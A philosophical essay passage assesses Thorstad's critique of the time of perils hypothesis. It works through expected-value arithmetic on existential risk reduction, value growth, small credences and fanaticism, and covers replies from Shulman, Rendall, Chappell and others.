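In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad says this argument raises questions too difficult to address within a paper. This is a large omission, because AI is also the biggest source of the pessimism he discusses. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, which is more than half of his total.

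In a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall argued that AI is a different kind of risk from nuclear war, which remains a risk every year that the weapons exist. The transition to superintelligent AI may happen only once, and if humanity survives it, much of the danger may be over. Superintelligence might also turn out to be impossible, in which case that danger never existed. Treating such a risk as if it recurred every century makes the future look shorter than it is.

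But surviving the transition would remove only the risk from AI itself. On Ord's numbers, the other risks would still come to several per cent. If they stayed at 8% a century after two perilous centuries, the 10% cut would be worth only about 0.2v without growth. For risk to fall to 0.1%, AI would have to suppress the other dangers as well, and Rendall accepts that some risk might persist unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. That system would have to be able to prevent engineered pandemics and the creation of hostile AI, and to stay benign for as long as the low risk was supposed to last. If it failed after ten centuries, humanity would fall far short of the thousands of safe centuries on which the figures in the growth table depend.

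## How likely the high-value futures must be

With cubic growth, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 96 billion v if risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries (a short time of perils), and 60.5v if it never falls. The gap is so large that the cut may have high expected value even for a pessimist who doubts that risk will fall. Expected value averages over models, weighting each by its probability. If she gives the short time of perils a one-in-a-million chance and constant risk the rest, the short time of perils still contributes about 96,000v, which is almost all of the cut's expected value, even though she thinks that model is almost certainly false.

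For someone who is sure of this century's risk, the identity becomes

V[X] = f × r × (p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + …)

where each p is her credence in a model (how likely she thinks it is) and each K is the value of survival in that model.

Small credences matter this much only if value grows. One chance in a million contributes 32v with quadratic growth, 0.016v with linear growth and less than 0.00002v with none. Without growth, she would need a credence of about 0.6% to double the Simple Model's 0.1v. Averaging over models therefore strengthens the value-growth reply, but her one chance in a million has to be the probability that risk falls and value also grows.

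### A safe state that lasts

Some of Thorstad's critics think lasting safety is far more likely than that. Carl Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, argued that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He was answering a post that proposed discounting future lives by the chance that they never exist, which leads to much the same arithmetic as constant risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils* quotes his reasons. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation could protect people from engineered diseases. Local production would let small economies regrow after a disaster, aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI systems might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expected the world to keep changing until it reached a stable arrangement,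 then stay there.

He put the chance of reaching such a state above 50%. At 50%, the 96 billion v becomes 48 billion v, a trivial loss on this scale. His list describes what technology could do more than what people will do with it, and a stable arrangement might not be safe. But his argument works even if the chance is much lower than 50%. He pointed out that an argument from constant risk works only if we are well over 99% sure that humanity will never reach a safe state.

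Shulman supported this with a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. When people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible rate determines the average over long periods. Suppose that risk after this century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving fifty more centuries would be one in 70,000 at the higher rate and 95% at the lower, which average to about 48%. Averaging the rates first, to about 10%, would wrongly give a chance of one in 200. Being only 50% confident in the low rate, rather than certain of it, at most halves the chance of survival, however far ahead we look.

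This helps the pessimist only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later. Suppose instead that she can't tell whether risk is 20% in *every* century, including this one, or 0.1% in every century. Without growth, the 10% cut is worth 0.1v in both cases, and therefore on average. Multiplying the average risk by the average value of survival gives about 5v, fifty times too much. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 post described this mistake as "borrowing" the risk reduction from permanently vulnerable worlds and the enormous future from permanently safe ones. With cubic growth, the correct average rises to about 300 million v, but nearly all of it comes from the world where she is wrong about the present danger.

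Another commenter argued that surviving many centuries would itself be evidence that risk was low. If forecasters expect a basketball team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the team was probably better than they thought rather than just lucky. Suppose someone is 99% confident that later risk will stay at 20% a century and gives the other 1% to a risk of 0.1%. Her credence in the low risk should rise to 46% if humanity survives twenty of those centuries, and to 89% if it survives thirty. Nobody has observed those centuries, so this gives no new reason to expect safety. The arithmetic is the same as Weitzman's, because most of the futures that last a long time are ones in which risk was low.

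### Thorstad's four answers

A strong version of the time of perils hypothesis holds that the perilous period is short and risk is very low afterwards. Thorstad accepted in 2022 that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million credence in this version makes reducing existential risk astronomically valuable, but he gave four replies.

Thorstad began with how small credences reduce expected value. Suppose the best way to help the far future looks 10¹⁵ times better than the best way to help people now. A credence of 10⁻⁵ in the time of perils reduces that factor to 10¹⁰. Doubts about the moral theory might remove another zero, and the possibility that the future will be bad might remove one more. Thorstad calls this "shedding zeroes". He thought uncertainty about the time of perils might remove three to ten zeroes by itself, leaving few to spare for other objections.

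He also argued that perils may recur, since today's dangerous technologies and reckless leaders won't be the last. Suppose that after two perilous centuries risk falls to 0.1% per century, except in every tenth century, when it returns to 20%. With cubic growth, the value of the 10% cut falls from 96 billion v to about 380,000v, and a one-in-a-million chance of this future contributes only about 0.4v. The loss is much smaller if growth comes early. In the earlier example of fast growth up to a ceiling, the same recurring risk reduces the value of the cut from 17 billion v to about 690 million v.

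Thorstad's other two answers are related. A longtermist, someone who gives priority to improving the far future, still has to argue for the time of perils hypothesis, even if she needs only a small probability. She can't get that probability from her starting assumptions, because the hypothesis is so specific. It requires risk to have risen recently, to be rising still, and yet to drop soon to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that. Thorstad suggested that without any supporting argument, most people would give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion.

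### Is permanently high risk less surprising?

One commenter replied that if risk is high now, every account of it is surprising. Risk can't always have been this high, or humanity would almost certainly be extinct already. It must have jumped, and the two main possibilities are that it will stay high or come down. The commenter saw no strong reason to prefer the first. He concluded that a lack of arguments for the time of perils couldn't push its probability below 10%, let alone below one in 100,000.

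A second commenter answered that a *short* time of perils followed by lasting safety is only one way risk could fall. Risk could also keep rising, oscillate or wander at random, and many of these paths leave it high for much of the future. If large changes are rare, the present level will probably persist. However, he doubted the exercise was worth much, because the risk comes from technology and we learn little from a prior that ignores it. The first commenter admitted that he had overlooked oscillation. He accepted that priors alone might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence that the time of perils hypothesis is false, but not much more.

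That concession leaves a credence of between one in ten and one in a thousand, and even the lower figure gives 96 million v with cubic growth. He also doubted that a risk that had spiked would fall far below its original level. The models used here don't require that, since a post-peril risk of 0.1% would still be ten times Ord's estimate for all natural risks. One in a billion therefore looks too low for the fall in risk alone, though the pessimist must multiply her probability for that fall by the chance that value grows.

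### The exchanges of 2025

In a May 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, David Mathers asked whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad properly. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the later growth-and-risk model, replied that every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism or the astronomical value of reducing existential risk "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". He worked through *The Scope of Longtermism* as his example. About the time of perils paper, he wrote only that he had emailed Thorstad an objection in November and followed up in February, and that Thorstad had said he was too busy to consider it. Trammell didn't state the objection, so it can't count for either side.

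Ryan Greenblatt pointed to Shulman's comment and extended the same reasoning to population. He argued that a very large future population is not vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group is clearly opposed. His argument bears on the value-growth reply, which needs a credence in growth as well as in safety. The argument doesn't depend on human birth rates, where Thorstad's evidence is strongest.

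In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo raised the possibility that preventing extinction this year might only postpone it until next year, a problem that averaging doesn't solve. The identity assumes that a world saved from catastrophe has the same prospects as any other surviving world, but saved worlds may be unusually fragile. Grilo knew of no model showing how much reducing near-term risk raises the chance of lasting safety. Using the identity requires such a model, or at least a reason to think that saved worlds are not much worse off than the rest.

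In October 2025, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. A model that implies low stakes can deserve 99% credence and still hardly affect the expected value. Chappell accused Thorstad of overlooking this in calling the time of perils "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive", since a hypothesis that is probably false and lacks conclusive support can still determine the expected value.

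The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument in December, in response to Thorstad's *Three mistakes* rather than the time of perils paper. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Together, these doubts reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of 100. But if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, a figure from one estimate, then lowering the risk by one part in 10²⁰ still saves an expected 10²⁶ lives, even after dividing by 100. He added that a civilisation certain to die out within 10,000 years might create enormous value first, which is the value-growth reply without the assumption that risk falls.

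Thorstad responded to both on his blog, in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He called their strategy the "nontrivial probability gambit", which meets a challenge to a bold claim by giving the claim a modest probability without new evidence. Anyone can do this for any claim. As an example, he invented a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and said he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless detailed stories about the future compete with one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. The version of the time of perils behind the largest estimates requires that risk is very high now, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad saw no obvious reason to put the probability of all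 this, combined with the assumptions about growth, near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

Some of these conditions are stricter than the value-growth reply needs. In the example where growth levels off after ten centuries, the 10% cut is worth about 1.5 billion v even if the safe period lasts only a hundred centuries and humanity then dies out. Mathers, commenting on the post, thought the carols were a poor comparison because very few people would ever want endless carols, while people in every period want to avoid disaster and will work to prevent it.

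Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and had used 1% as an illustration for readers who roughly shared his view of the probabilities. He found Shulman's case reasonably plausible, and said Thorstad couldn't treat his own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. He also repeated his earlier charge that Thorstad seems to assume interstellar settlement could not possibly happen within two thousand years. Chappell thought nobody should be that confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries ahead.

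The charge seems too strong as a reading of Thorstad. When a commenter suggested in 2022 that humanity might settle a million planets in twenty centuries, Thorstad doubted it but said he wouldn't rule it out in principle. But the charge has force as a point about the calculation. If settlement brought safety and cubic growth after twenty perilous centuries, the 10% cut would be worth 1.8 billion v, so a 1% credence in this scenario would contribute 18 million v. Thorstad would have to go beyond doubting early settlement and give it a probability of around one in a billion before its contribution became small.

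Thorstad replied to Chappell that academic readers already know uncertainty matters. He doesn't state his own probabilities in papers because he hasn't argued for them in enough detail, and he writes "inconclusive" so that readers can decide how badly the arguments fail. Mathers objected that an author can withhold his own credence and still tell readers how low theirs must be for the criticism to work. This seems right. *High risk, low reward* shows that a pessimist needs the time of perils hypothesis, but "needs" suggests she has to believe it, when a small credence may be enough.

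### How many zeroes growth supplies

Thorstad's strongest point is that the reductions from small credences compound. In a podcast interview quoted in Mathers's thread, he said that audiences answer each of his papers separately, giving up perhaps eight orders of magnitude over population and nine over the time of perils while remaining longtermists. He asks whether they could accept all of these reductions together and still be longtermists. That depends on how many orders of magnitude they start with, most of which come from growth.

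Reflective Altruism quotes Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Suppose the money raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by that amount. The table shows how many times more life this long-term spending produces than Tarsney's short-term project, which produces 10,000 years of healthy life per million dollars. It assumes that risk is 20% until it falls and again that a century contains 800 billion years of life.

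| Growth in value | Risk never falls | Risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 640 |
| Linear | 20 | 640,000 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 1.3 billion |
| Cubic | 2,400 | 3.8 trillion |
| Eightfold a century for ten centuries, then level | 600 million | 680 billion |

Without growth in future value, falling risk gives the long-term project less than a thousandfold advantage, which a credence of one in a thousand in the time of perils would cancel. With cubic growth, the advantage is more than a trillionfold. The project would then still be millions of times better at a credence of one in a million, but not if the credence were one in ten billion and other doubts reduced the advantage by several more orders of magnitude.

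The zeroes can't simply be added together, however. If the same development would bring both safety and a much larger population, as space settlement or a benign superintelligence might, then a longtermist who has already discounted for the improbability of one shouldn't discount in full again for the other. Doubts about whether the future will be good also have a different effect, because they can make the expected value of survival zero or negative. If a safe future is 55% likely to be good and 45% likely to be equally bad, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if a good future were certain. At 50% the expected value is zero, and below that it is negative. Growth makes a bad future worse by as much as it makes a good one better. A commenter on Thorstad's post made the general point against Chappell that one huge positive term doesn't settle a sum that may also contain huge negative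 ones.

### Tiny probabilities

Even if the sum favours the pessimist, she may be relying on a kind of reasoning that many people reject. Tarsney concluded in his paper on the epistemic challenge that the case for longtermism looks robust for those who "don't mind premising our choices on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs", but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on such probabilities. Philosophers call the willingness to base choices on them *fanaticism*. Those who reject it may ignore probabilities below some threshold. Reflective Altruism lists thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ for Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ for Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for Bradley Monton.

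An action's chance of securing a valuable future is the product of two small probabilities: the chance that it prevents a catastrophe and the credence in a safe and valuable future. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall put the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and argued that longtermists therefore don't need tiny probabilities. Asked why he chose 5%, he called it his subjective judgement and said 0.5% would be too low. If 10% is right and also covers growth in value, spending a billion dollars has about a one-in-a-million chance of securing the valuable future. This is Borel's threshold, but societies regularly spend money to prevent risks of that size.

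With a one-in-a-million credence, the same billion dollars has one chance in 10¹¹, far below the thresholds of Condorcet and Borel but above Monton's. A single donor who gives $10,000 has one chance in 10¹⁶, below all three. People who reject fanaticism disagree about whether to judge her donation alone or as part of everyone's effort. If the case for giving also depends on a decision theory and a moral theory in which she has only small credences, as Thorstad expects, even the collective effort could fall below Monton's threshold.

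Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism and takes it much further. He suggests that even a one in a trillion chance of a population of 2 to the power of a quadrillion would outweigh everything else, and that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value infinite. It would stay infinite however many orders of magnitude were cut from the estimate. But as a commenter on his post observed, every option then has infinite expected value, since some chance of an infinite future remains whatever anyone does.

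A pessimist who doesn't want to rely on very small probabilities has to defend a credence of at least a few per cent in a future that is safe, much more valuable than the present, and good on balance. Shulman and Rendall give reasons for assigning that much credence to safety, but their estimates don't cover the other two conditions. To defeat her case, Thorstad doesn't have to show that the combination is as improbable as the time of carols. If he can show that its probability is only one in a million, expected value may still favour her position, but she would have to accept a gamble that Condorcet and Borel would have told her to ignore.
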